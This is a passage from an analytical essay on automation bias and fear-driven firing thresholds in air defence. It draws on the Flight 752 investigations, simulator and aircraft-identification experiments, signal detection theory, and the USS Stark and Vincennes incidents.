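According to this timeline, the operator fired 43 seconds after the misidentification and 20 seconds after the reported call. Hajizadeh may have meant only the last part of the sequence, but these times do not support a ten-second decision. The Iran AAIB got its launch information from the armed forces and checked it against videos, radar data and the flight recorders. The Canadian team criticised much of the Iranian report but found nothing to contradict its times.

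Both accounts give a larger role to another error. According to the Iranian report, the crew had moved the vehicle about 100 metres at 04:54 and failed to realign its direction system with north, so directions on the display were off by 105 degrees. The airliner was coming from the southeast, where the airport was, but seemed to be coming from the southwest, the direction of Iraq. The Canadian team judged that a misalignment was likely but questioned Iran's explanation, because such a short move does not normally require realigning the system.

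Watching the track for longer would not have corrected its direction, but the misalignment did not affect its speed or height. The airliner was climbing, and its last recorded airspeed was 250 knots (about 130 metres per second). *Destruction of Ukrainian Jet in Iranian Airspace*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, argued that the air defence crew should easily have seen that this flight pattern did not match an American missile or strike aircraft.

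The Canadian team was less certain because it did not know how precisely the Tor-M1 displayed height, or whether this vehicle had IFF equipment that could query a civilian transponder. Russian sets may use a different radio band. The team wrote that a well-maintained Tor-M1 should let an operator tell a cruise missile from a large airliner, but that the system cannot easily do so by itself. Crews therefore normally depend on a command network that has the positions of civilian flights.

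It is unclear why that network did not help. Iran's report says the coordination centre's recordings do not contain the operator's message. Hajizadeh suggested a clogged network or jamming. *Command and Control Failures*, a chapter of the Canadian analysis, says the link or the people at the command unit may have been overloaded. Janes (2020), a defence publication, pointed out that an answered call might have exposed the alignment error, because the centre had cleared the airliner to depart.

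OPSGROUP's *UIA Flight 752 Iran military shot down plane after chain of errors* reports that, according to Iran's July 2020 findings, the operator broke the approved procedure by firing without an answer. The Canadian team thought it very unlikely that the operator had authority to launch without approval, and found no evidence that anyone had ordered the shot.

Bode and Watts argue that the speed of air defence systems is one reason operators cannot deliberate properly. They include flight 752 among their cases, but the operator in that case seems to have had time for at least a quick check of the airliner's speed and height. Neither investigation establishes that software had labelled the airliner hostile. The case is better evidence of human misidentification on a misaligned display than of automation bias, and applying it to machine-learned classifiers would require a further inference.

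The crew may also have had a chance to find the error before flight 752 took off. Four airliners left the same airport between 05:00 and 05:39, after the vehicle's reported move. Iran says the vehicle was on standby until 06:07, in which case the operator would not have seen them. The Canadian team found that hard to believe of a unit on high alert. If the radar was on, those departures would also have appeared in the wrong direction. Comparing them with the command network's picture could have revealed the misalignment at least half an hour before the operator fired.

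## How a label on the screen changes the operator's judgement

A hostile label can change how an operator treats the evidence even when there is time to check it. In the airfield example, one operator might approve the shot at the mislabelled jet without looking at its speed and height. A second might misread them, and a third might read both correctly and still follow the label. All three approve the shot, so the shot alone is not enough to tell how the label influenced each of them.

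### How the label influences a decision

An operator may rely on the label instead of searching for evidence. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) traces this explanation to a 1998 study of airline cockpits by Mosier and colleagues, who described automation bias as a mental shortcut that replaces a careful search for information. Reading "hostile cruise missile" takes less effort than comparing a track's speed, height and course with those of a landing jet. The shortcut usually gives the right answer, so people have good reason to keep using it.

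A label can also affect how an operator reads later evidence, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a hostile label is right 72% of the time, or 49 times for every 19 times it is wrong. A steady descent towards the airfield is about equally likely from a missile and a landing jet, so it should not change those odds. But an operator who has just read "missile" may treat the descent as twice as likely to come from a missile. The operator's odds then become 98 to 19, or 84%. If the operator misreads the jet's course and speed in the same way, the odds rise to 392 to 19, or 95%, although none of these observations makes a missile more likely.

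Experiments in medicine are consistent with anchoring. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, wrong AI recommendations made radiologists of all experience levels less accurate at reading mammograms. But radiologists who accepted the recommendations without looking at the images would make the same mistakes, so the drop in accuracy does not prove that anchoring caused it.

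A label can draw attention away from the raw data even if the operator has not decided to rely on the label. An operator who is following ten tracks and listening to a radio tends to look at whatever seems unresolved. A track labelled friendly seems resolved, so a hostile aircraft with that label may go unnoticed. A hostile label draws attention to the track, but the operator may focus on the label and the engagement controls and not check the height figure.

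Finally, the label can make responsibility seem shared. An operator who thinks of classification as the software's job may feel less need to check it. The Belgian cadets and officers in Salatino's experiment felt somewhat less responsible for their decisions when they had AI advice. People may also follow a system they do not particularly trust. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment tools could reliably predict behaviour but preferred to use them because this reduced their own professional risk. Jovchevski and colleagues attribute this to institutional incentives rather than overrating the tool, so they do not count it as automation bias. An operator could similarly approve a shot on a doubtful label because the decision would be easier to defend afterwards.

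These influences call for different remedies. Alberdi and colleagues (2009), who reviewed errors in the use of computer support, warned that calling all such behaviour "over-reliance" can lead organisations to correct the wrong problem. For example, telling operators to trust the label less will not help an operator who already doubts it but never checked the track's height.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which a person does not consult contrary evidence that was within reach, from strong automation bias, in which the person considers that evidence and follows the system anyway. They exclude evidence that the person could not realistically have used, for example because of an unreasonable workload. An operator whose nine seconds run out before the check is finished might therefore not count as biased. Their definition seems too narrow, because an operator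 can also overrate a label when there is no evidence against it, by treating a 72% chance as a certainty.

### Attention and complacency

Researchers used to study automation bias and complacency separately. Complacency means that people detect fewer malfunctions when a system does a task than when they do it by hand. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and proposed a common explanation based on attention. They found that complacency occurs when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention.

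An operator in a missile battery might cut back on checking the classification software before neglecting other tasks. Answering the radio, watching other tracks and reporting to a superior all get worse without attention, but the software does not seem to, because it keeps producing labels whether or not anyone checks them. The labels are usually right, so nothing goes wrong and the operator checks a little less the next day. When the software eventually mislabels a jet, the operator may not be looking at the height figure on the screen that would reveal the mistake. The same inattention produces an omission error if the software misses a threat and a commission error if it proposes a shot at a friendly aircraft.

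Divided attention cannot be the whole explanation. Jovchevski and colleagues report that a review by Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in people with only one task, such as interpreting a heart tracing or looking for cancer on a scan. Parasuraman and Manzey acknowledged that there was little evidence on what happens in a commission error. People might give the system's advice more weight than they should relative to what they see themselves, or look at the contrary evidence without taking it in.

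According to Parasuraman and Manzey, people show more bias when a system recommends a specific action than when it only helps them analyse the situation. Semi-automatic air defence systems recommend an action when they propose an engagement. A screen that only showed the jet's speed, height and distance side by side might lead to less bias, but it would leave more of the work to the operator.

Cummings, who wrote about automation bias in time-critical military systems in 2004, defined it as occurring when a person "disregards or does not search for contradictory information" after accepting a computer's solution as correct (quoted in Jovchevski and colleagues). This definition covers both the operator who never looks at the height and the one who looks and ignores it. It also places the mistake at the moment the operator accepts the solution, because after that the operator sees no reason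 to spend several seconds on a check.

### The founding experiments

In 1992, Mosier and colleagues had pilots handle an engine fire in a flight simulator. An automated checklist advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of the pilots did so, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25% made that mistake.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick followed this with an experiment published in 1999 as *Does automation bias decision-making?* Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on the research programme. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights lasting a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or when a gauge moved into a red zone.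 The gauge stayed in the red zone for ten seconds unless they responded.

Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could make mistakes but said the gauges and map were always accurate. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Both groups had the same events and instruments, so the difference is good evidence that having the aid made people less watchful.

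The students also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, or 65%. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six. These errors had no comparison group, because people without an aid cannot follow its instructions. Anyone who had looked at the gauges or the map and believed them would have avoided all six errors.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described the results as a cause for alarm about cockpit design. That concern is fair for the events on which the aid failed, but over all 100 events the students with the aid did better, with about 89 correct responses compared with 84. Removing the aid would have prevented one kind of error but caused more of another. For an air defence crew, the type of error matters more than the total, because firing at an airliner has far worse consequences than pressing a button for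 the wrong gauge.

The students underestimated the aid. When it gave an instruction, it was right about 94% of the time, but on average they guessed 82%. They still followed most of its wrong instructions, so overtrust in the ordinary sense can't fully explain their mistakes. Their beliefs about the aid did make some difference, since students who thought it gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them. The students who made the most errors also tended to agree that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and map. This is only a correlation, and the students answered the question afterwards, so some may have been rationalising their behaviour.

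Skitka repeated the task with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs, and the pairs did not do significantly better. On average, participants followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Prompting them to verify each instruction made no significant difference either, but explaining automation bias in advance reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed. The pairs' result suggests that a second busy person in the command module is a weak safeguard. It does not rule out a benefit from someone whose only job is to check, because the second student in each pair had to solve arithmetic problems as well as watch the screen.

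Skitka then tested whether people ignored the gauges or saw them and gave them too little weight. She asked 70 students to imagine flying a twin-engine aircraft. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, each with a stated reliability for the computer and for the gauges. They generally followed the more reliable source, and when the two were equally reliable they showed no significant preference for the computer. A similar study about a car gave the same overall result.

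She concluded that people in the simulator had probably failed to check the gauges, rather than checking them and discounting what they showed. This is plausible, but the students in the aircraft story had an easier task. They read both sources before choosing, knew exactly how reliable each one was and did not have to control a joystick. The average also hid differences between these students, some of whom regularly leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges.

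The contrast between the two settings is partly encouraging for air defence, because it suggests that people can weigh a label sensibly when the contrary evidence is equally prominent. But a real operator rarely knows how reliable the label and the contrary evidence are for a given track, and has only seconds to find that evidence.

### Why people miss more of a reliable aid's mistakes

The more often a system is right, the less an operator gains from each check. An operator who checks 50 labels from a system that is right 99% of the time has about a 61% chance of finding no mistakes. If the system is right 90% of the time, that chance is only 0.5%. The first operator has probably spent time and effort on 50 checks without finding a mistake, so it would be natural to check less often.

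Lyell and Coiera's review, as quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people in experiments made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was constantly very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied between high and low. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin take this to mean that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. But the two aids differed in consistency as well as average accuracy, so consistency could also explain the result. Occasional bad performance reminds users to check an aid's output, which steadily mediocre performance might not do.

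A higher share of missed mistakes does not always mean a higher number. The number of mistakes that get past the operator is

(number of wrong labels) × (share of wrong labels the operator fails to catch).

Suppose one system gives five wrong labels in every 100 and its operator catches 80% of them, so one gets through. A better system gives only two wrong labels in 100, but its operator has stopped checking carefully and catches 30%, so 1.4 get through. If the software improved again and gave one wrong label in 200, only 0.5 per 100 would get through even if the operator caught none of them. Improving the software therefore helps eventually, but more errors can get through at first if the crew becomes careless faster than the system becomes accurate.

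Relying heavily on a very reliable system can be the right choice. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots launching from an aircraft carrier. The U.S. Navy tells them to keep their hands off the control stick during the catapult launch, because the computer sets the aircraft's angle better than they can and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. The pilots still monitor the launch. But catapult launches are much alike, whereas an air defence battery may encounter aircraft that its designers did not expect.

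An air defence crew's experience of the system as a whole may also be a poor guide to the accuracy of its hostile labels. In the earlier example, the software labelled 98% of all tracks correctly, but only 72% of its hostile labels were right. A crew that had watched the software identify hundreds of friendly aircraft correctly would have good reason to trust it in general, and could easily extend that trust to its hostile labels, which are the least reliable.

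### Experiments on aircraft identification

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested automation bias with a task closer to air defence. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. The samples were representative of all adults in seven of the countries, but only of urban adults in China and Russia.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary. They learned to look at the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds, in which the experimenters hid parts of the aircraft to different degrees. Participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The experimenters told them that the advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, and that this adviser was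 either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right. In some rounds, participants got no advice and could not change their answer.

People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little background relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If the same holds for military crews, a short introduction to AI could make them more prone to automation bias than no introduction at all. But the study compared people who already differed in background and did not train anyone, so it cannot show what effect a course would have. It also included very few people who knew much about AI, and only 25 of the 9,000 participants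 answered both of the survey's factual questions correctly.

Horowitz and Kahn argued that members of the public were suitable participants because there was no reason to think that military personnel would do the task differently. In May 2025, they and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy. The cadets did it differently from a comparison group of 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

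Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin measured automation bias only when the advice came from an AI, and only in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer.

| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of all counted trials | 3.9% (20 trials) | 9.0% (143 trials) |
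| Switched to wrong advice, predicted for trials with wrong advice only | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow correct advice, as a share of all counted trials | 44.4% (229 trials) | 45.1% (718 trials) |

The two sets of rates for wrong advice differ because they have different denominators. The lower rates are shares of all counted trials, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could make this mistake. The higher rates come from a statistical model based on 870 trials from both groups in which the advice was wrong. These are more relevant to a mislabelled jet because they estimate how often people follow the AI when it is wrong. Their 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public.

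By either measure, cadets followed wrong advice about half as often. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest that military education and training with AI may be the reason, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Cadets were also much better at the task itself, and people who can do a task need less advice. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than chance. Cadets still did better after the model adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The cadets also took part three years after the public did, and all of them came from one American institution.

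Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The public changed theirs about equally often in both cases. Neither group followed the AI significantly more than the human analyst, so the experiment may have measured how people respond to advice in general rather than to machines in particular.

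In both groups, people failed to follow correct advice far more often than they switched to wrong advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin treat this as algorithm aversion, though they note that people may have kept their answers out of confidence in their own judgement rather than distrust of the AI.

The counts also seem to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant, although Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin describe filtering for trials in which it contradicted the participant's first answer. With 702 people doing five easier rounds each, there were 3,510 trials, and about 45% of the public's trials had AI advice. That would be roughly 1,580 trials, almost the same as the 1,592 in the count, and the cadets' numbers match in the same way. If the counts do include trials with agreement, a cadet who was right at first, saw that the AI agreed and kept the answer would be counted as having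 rejected correct advice. The true rate of algorithm aversion would then be lower than 44%. The rates for wrong advice would also understate how often the AI led people to abandon a correct answer, because someone who had already made the same mistake as the AI had nothing to change.

### When people abandon a correct judgement

The aircraft experiments measure something close to strong automation bias, because participants had looked at the evidence and given an answer before the advice arrived. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a larger effect in a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues. Participants in a game decided whether to cooperate with a partner, based on the partner's past choices. Among those who judged the partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated when they had no advice, and 44% did when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. The same advice labelled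 as coming from a human expert had no significant effect.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that whether trust in a system is justified depends on how well the system performs, rather than on the person's confidence. They are replying to the objection that someone who is unsure of an answer and knows that the AI is usually better has a good reason to defer to it. They imagine a loan officer who knows that an AI was trained on few applicants with irregular incomes. If the officer follows its advice on such an applicant because it has been right about others, he is biased, however unsure he was of his own view.

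That reply works for the loan officer, who had a specific reason to doubt the system. But someone who drops a correct answer is not necessarily biased, since even a person who is wise to follow a better adviser will sometimes be misled. The pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues offers a test. In 67 cases, the experts adopted an AI estimate that contradicted their own. The change improved the answer in 29 cases and replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one in 38. The experts therefore did slightly worse in these cases than if they had kept their own estimates, which suggests that they were not good at judging when to defer.

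The same test would be useful in air defence. If the label led operators to change their minds about 67 tracks, the number of those changes that were right would matter more than how often the operators had followed the software.

### From the laboratory to the command module

An operator in semi-automatic mode usually sees the label before forming any view of the track. In the West Point experiment, participants had to study the aircraft and commit to an answer before seeing the advice, so the advice could not replace their search for evidence or affect how they first read it. They may also have been reluctant to change their answers. The experiment may therefore understate how strongly a label influences someone who sees it first.

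Skitka's simulator was closer to semi-automatic control in this respect, because the aid's instruction arrived while participants were busy with something else, and they had to look elsewhere on the screen to check it. They followed 65% of the wrong instructions. The tasks and participants were too different for a direct comparison with the 8.3% at West Point, but an estimate of wrongful authorisations depends heavily on which experiment is used. In the example with 1,000 tracks, the software gave 19 false hostile labels. If operators approved fire on 8.3% of them, there would be one or two wrongful authorisations, compared with about 12 at 65%, though neither figure is a forecast for a real crew.

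Unlike the participants, real crews also train on one system for months, may have heard about its faults and have procedures that specify what to check. This should help, but experience is not reliable protection. Jovchevski and colleagues note that Mosier's 1998 study found experienced pilots more likely than inexperienced ones to make omission errors. Most cadets will never operate a missile battery, and Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin themselves call for similar experiments with serving officers and non-commissioned officers.

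In the aircraft experiments, the experimenters chose at random whether the advice would be right instead of using a working classifier. The advice was wrong in about half the trials, even when they described the adviser as thoroughly tested. A fielded system that failed so often would soon lose its crew's trust. With a good system, an operator might work for weeks without seeing a wrong label, and Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that the operator would then be more likely to miss one when it appeared. A learned classifier could also repeat the same mistake on one kind of aircraft, whereas the errors in the experiments followed no pattern that participants could have learned.

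The largest difference is in the consequences of a mistake. A cadet who misidentified an aircraft in the survey lost nothing, and the bonus for taking part was 0.1% of the points in a course. Skitka varied the danger in her imaginary cockpit by placing the nearest airport close by or far away, but this did not change which source the students followed. However, a student imagining a distant airport is not afraid, and no participant in these experiments had to worry that rejecting a correct label would let a missile through.

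## Why the fear of letting a threat through lowers the bar for firing

An operator knows that if a hostile label is right and nobody fires, people nearby may die within seconds. Fear of that outcome can lower how sure the operator wants to be before approving a shot. The operator may then approve fire on a track that is probably friendly, even while judging the label's reliability correctly.

### The firing threshold

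Let P be the probability that a track is hostile, given everything the operator knows about it. If the operator fires, there is a 1 − P chance that the shot is wrongful, at a cost of C_shot. If the operator holds fire, there is a P chance of a missed threat, at a cost of C_miss. These costs can include deaths, damage and anything else at stake. Firing is the better choice when

P × C_miss > (1 − P) × C_shot.

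Adding P × C_shot to both sides and then dividing by the sum of the two costs gives

P > C_shot ÷ (C_shot + C_miss).

The firing threshold is the probability that a track is hostile above which the operator authorises fire. If a missed threat counts four times as much as a wrongful shot, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. Of every five tracks exactly at that threshold, four on average are not hostile. Firing on all five and holding fire on all five are equally bad, because four wrongful shots count as much as one missed threat.

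| Cost of a missed threat, relative to a wrongful shot | Firing threshold |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 80% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 4 times | 20% |
| 8 times | 11% |
| 20 times | 5% |

The harm from each error depends on what the track might be. If it is either a cruise missile that would kill 40 soldiers or a friendly jet with a crew of two, and only deaths count, missing the missile is 20 times as bad as shooting down the jet, so the threshold for firing is about a 5% probability that the track is a missile. If it is either a small drone that would damage an empty hangar or an airliner with 176 people aboard, the threshold is close to 100%. An operator who applied one threshold to every track would get some of these decisions badly wrong.

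The formula assumes that the operator must either fire or hold fire now. Earlier in the nine-second window, the operator can also wait for another radar update, so the threshold is exact only at the last moment. Interceptors sometimes miss, but this does not change the threshold if they are equally likely to hit hostile and friendly aircraft, because the hit rate then multiplies both sides of the comparison.

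In the earlier example, a hostile label was right 72% of the time. An operator with a 20% threshold and no other evidence would approve fire on all 68 tracks with that label, including the 19 that were not hostile. Automation bias would not be needed to explain these wrongful authorisations, because the operator could know exactly how unreliable the label was and still approve every shot. With only the label to go on, the operator would hold fire only if they weighed a wrongful shot at least 2.6 times as heavily as a missed threat.

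The landing jets were a harder case, because a hostile label on a track like theirs was right only 11.4% of the time. An operator with a 20% threshold would hold fire, but one who counted a missed threat as eight times worse than a mistaken shot would fire, because 11.4% is just above that operator's threshold of 11.1%.

A low threshold for firing also makes it harder for a check to stop a shot. When a "hostile" label is right 72% of the time, the odds are 49 to 19 that the track is hostile. An operator who fires whenever the probability that a track is hostile is at least 20% will hold fire only if the check lowers those odds below 1 to 4. That takes evidence about ten times as likely to come from a friendly aircraft as from a hostile one. With a 50% threshold, evidence 2.6 times as likely would be enough.

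In the earlier model of one observation per second, each 70% reliable, the operator with the 20% threshold would need friendly observations to lead by three to hold fire, while the operator with the 50% threshold would need a lead of two. If the track was a friendly jet and the operators had four seconds to check it, the first would reach the required lead 34% of the time and the second 70%, even though both read the evidence equally well.

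### Telling a low threshold from poor discrimination

Signal detection theory treats separately how well people can tell two things apart and how readily they respond. It represents how hostile each track looks to the operator as a point on a scale. Hostile tracks score higher on average than other tracks, but the two groups overlap. The operator fires on any track above a chosen point, called the criterion.

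The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is a measure of discrimination called d′ ("d-prime"). If both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, then

d′ = z(share of hostile tracks fired on) − z(share of other tracks fired on),

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The table shows three invented crews, with the criterion measured from the average for non-hostile tracks.

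| Crew | d′ | Criterion | Hostile tracks fired on | Other tracks fired on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm crew with a good display | 2 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| Fearful crew with a good display | 2 | 0.3 | 96% | 38% |
| Crew with a poor display | 1 | 0.3 | 76% | 38% |

An investigator who counted only wrongful shots could not tell the fearful crew from the crew with the poor display, because both fire on the same share of non-hostile tracks. However, the fearful crew misses 4% of hostile tracks, while the other misses 24%. A better display would let the crew with the poor one reduce both wrongful shots and missed threats. The fearful crew could fire fewer wrongful shots by raising its criterion, but it would then miss more threats.

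The best criterion depends on the base rate as well as the costs. For an operator with a 20% threshold, the evidence must favour "hostile" by a factor of at least

(share of other tracks ÷ share of hostile tracks) × (C_shot ÷ C_miss).

If 5% of tracks are hostile, the threshold for firing is 19 × ¼, or 4.75. If half are hostile, it falls to 0.25, so the operator should fire even on a track whose appearance somewhat favours "friendly". Even a calm operator should therefore fire on weaker evidence once an attack begins. But an operator who wrongly believes that an attack has begun will do the same, and an observer could not distinguish this from a greater fear of missing a threat.

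### What moves the threshold

A recent loss can change both how an operator weighs a missed threat against a mistaken shot and how many tracks the operator expects to be hostile. A strike on a ground target in Kabul in August 2021 illustrates the second effect. Days after a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops and 169 Afghans at the airport, U.S. forces attacked a white Toyota they believed was carrying another bomb. They killed an aid worker and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

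*Pentagon watchdog finds no misconduct in deadly Afghan drone strike* (Los Angeles Times, 2021) reports that Lieutenant General Sami Said, who reviewed the strike, concluded that the forces genuinely believed the car was an imminent threat. His review pointed to confirmation bias, in that they were too quick to conclude that what they saw matched the intelligence. If so, the bombing may have raised their estimate of P more than it lowered their threshold. He recommended having someone with the strike team whose job was to question such conclusions.

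A missile aimed at a ship or a battery may also kill the operator deciding whether to shoot it down, whereas firing at a friendly jet usually puts the operator in no physical danger. An operator who gives extra weight to their own survival, or to that of friends in the same crew, has a higher C_miss and therefore a lower threshold for firing. This applies especially to a track labelled as an anti-radiation missile, which would be heading for the battery's own radar.

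Self-defence rules can set the threshold for firing. Under the U.S. Navy's 1991 training manual, sailors with little time were to assume that a contact without a correct IFF reply was an enemy, which in effect set a low threshold. A rule that requires some further sign of hostile intent protects a friendly aircraft whose transponder has failed, but it gives a real attacker more time to get close.

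Operators give more weight to an error they expect to be blamed for. Suppose an operator gives a wrongful shot a weight of 1 and a missed threat a weight of 4, which puts the threshold for firing at 20%. If the operator also fears that a missed threat would end their career, and this adds 5 to its weight, the threshold falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. If they expected to lose their career over a wrongful shot instead, the threshold would rise to 6 ÷ (6 + 4), or 60%. Even then, they would approve a shot on a label that was right 72% of the time.

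### Harm from acting and from doing nothing

Some evidence also suggests that people would be reluctant to fire. Many judge a harm they cause by acting as worse than an equal harm they allow by doing nothing, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that would prevent it but could kill some. Many would not vaccinate a child even if the vaccine killed fewer children than the disease.

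An operator who felt the same way might count a death from the battery's own missile twice as heavily as before. With the original weights of 1 and 4, that would raise the threshold from 20% to 2 ÷ (2 + 4), or 33%. Omission bias could therefore be real and still leave the threshold far below 72%. The algorithm aversion in the aircraft experiments also points towards restraint, but nobody in those experiments had to cause or allow a death.

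A recent loss may reverse omission bias. Zeelenberg and colleagues (2002), in *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret*, asked people about football coaches who lost a match after either changing their team or leaving it alone. People expected more regret from the coach who had made changes, unless the team had also lost its previous match, in which case they expected more regret from the coach who had changed nothing.

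An air defence crew that has just lost people to a missile resembles the coach whose team lost the previous match. The crew's job is to stop attacks, so its members may also see holding fire as neglect of duty, while a parent who declines a vaccine might not see that choice the same way. But imagining a coach's regret is very different from deciding whether to fire a missile, and we cannot tell from these experiments which tendency would be stronger in a real crew.

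### USS Stark, 1987

On the night of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi warplane hit the American frigate USS Stark with two Exocet anti-ship missiles in the Persian Gulf, and the ship did not fire in its own defence. The attack killed 37 sailors and injured 21, according to the Associated Press' *Stark Capt. Reprimanded, Won't Be Court-Martialed*. Iraq called it a mistake, and the United States accepted that explanation.

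Captain Glenn Brindel said in the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* that the crew had tracked the aircraft from 200 miles away and sent it two radio warnings. A lookout saw the first missile two to three minutes after the second warning. Brindel also said that the rules at the time treated Iraqi aircraft as friendly and limited when he could fire on them.

The *Stark*'s crew had good reason to expect no attack. Iraq was at war with Iran and nearly an ally of the United States. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, Iraq's air force had flown 330 missions against shipping in the previous nine months and hit 40 ships, but neither Iraq nor Iran had attacked an American warship. The aircraft's flight was typical of those missions.

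Even if one mission in 330 had been an attack on an American ship, the probability that any given mission was an attack would have been 0.3%. Firing on the aircraft based on that probability alone would have made sense only if a missed threat counted over 300 times as much as a wrongful shot. A suspicious approach to the ship would have raised the probability, but the increase would have had to be large to justify firing.

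The Navy's investigator, Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, nevertheless found serious failures of command. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reported his conclusion that the Stark's combat system could have defended the ship before the first missile hit if the crew had used it properly. His team accused Brindel of "laxness".

The Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar* reports that Brindel admitted shortcomings among the crew on watch but blamed the ship's radars and electronics, contradicting the Navy's findings. If he was right, a lower firing threshold might not have saved the ship, because the crew would still have lacked the warning it needed.

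If Sharp was right, the crew could have done much more before deciding whether to fire. Preparing weapons and decoys does little harm if the aircraft is no threat, so it is worth doing even when an attack is very unlikely. The formula for firing leaves out these steps, and taking them early gives a crew more time to decide whether to fire.

Sharp considered the rules of engagement sufficient for the ship to defend itself, but the U.S. Naval Institute article argued that authorising a captain to take stronger action is not the same as expecting him to take it. That expectation changed after the attack. President Reagan said that American warships were now under orders to defend themselves, while the admiral commanding in the Gulf said that the rules of engagement had not changed. The Navy reprimanded Brindel and his weapons officer, and both left the service instead of facing a court-martial.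 Other captains could conclude that holding fire had become personally riskier, whatever the written rules allowed.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

Less than 14 months later, on 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian patrol boats in the same waters when its radar picked up Iran Air flight 655, which had just taken off from Bandar Abbas in southern Iran. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter, and Captain Will Rogers ordered the launch of two Standard missiles, which destroyed it nine miles from the ship.

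The ship's own data indicated an airliner. The crew believed the aircraft was diving at a fighter's speed, but the recordings showed it flying more slowly and climbing inside a civilian air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. Crew members also reported a transponder code associated with Iranian F-14s. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, a critical account, reports that the aircraft was continuously transmitting a different code, in Mode III, and that the recordings do not support the crew's version.

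Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official investigation, concluded that stress from the fight with the boats, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stress of first-time combat blamed for downing of Iranian jet* reported that the crew had never been in combat before and that the investigators found no malfunction in the Aegis radar.

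The crew's expectations thus overrode correct output from the automation, and its main error was in what it believed about the aircraft. If the aircraft really had been an F-14 diving at the ship during a battle, P would have been high enough to justify firing even for someone who counted both mistakes equally, so an unusually low threshold is not needed to explain the shot.

Fear may still have contributed to that belief. An officer who expects an attack may accept the first report of a descent without checking the height again, or may mishear an ambiguous report as a warning. P and the costs are separate in the formula, but a person who fears one outcome may also come to think it more likely. Fogarty's finding of unconscious distortion fits this explanation, although it does not separate fear from the effects of noise, workload and inexperience.

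The frigate USS Sides was tracking the same aircraft. According to the Iran Chamber Society account, its crew judged the airliner non-hostile and turned to other matters seconds before the Vincennes fired. Sailors on both ships would have known about the attack on the Stark, so the memory of it cannot explain the mistake by itself. The Vincennes was fighting patrol boats at the time, which would have made an air attack seem more likely and left its crew less attention for the data.

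The official account also changed. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first told the public that the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its normal corridor. Fogarty found that it was at 10,000 feet and climbing, was flying at 400 to 475 miles per hour and had stayed in the corridor, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

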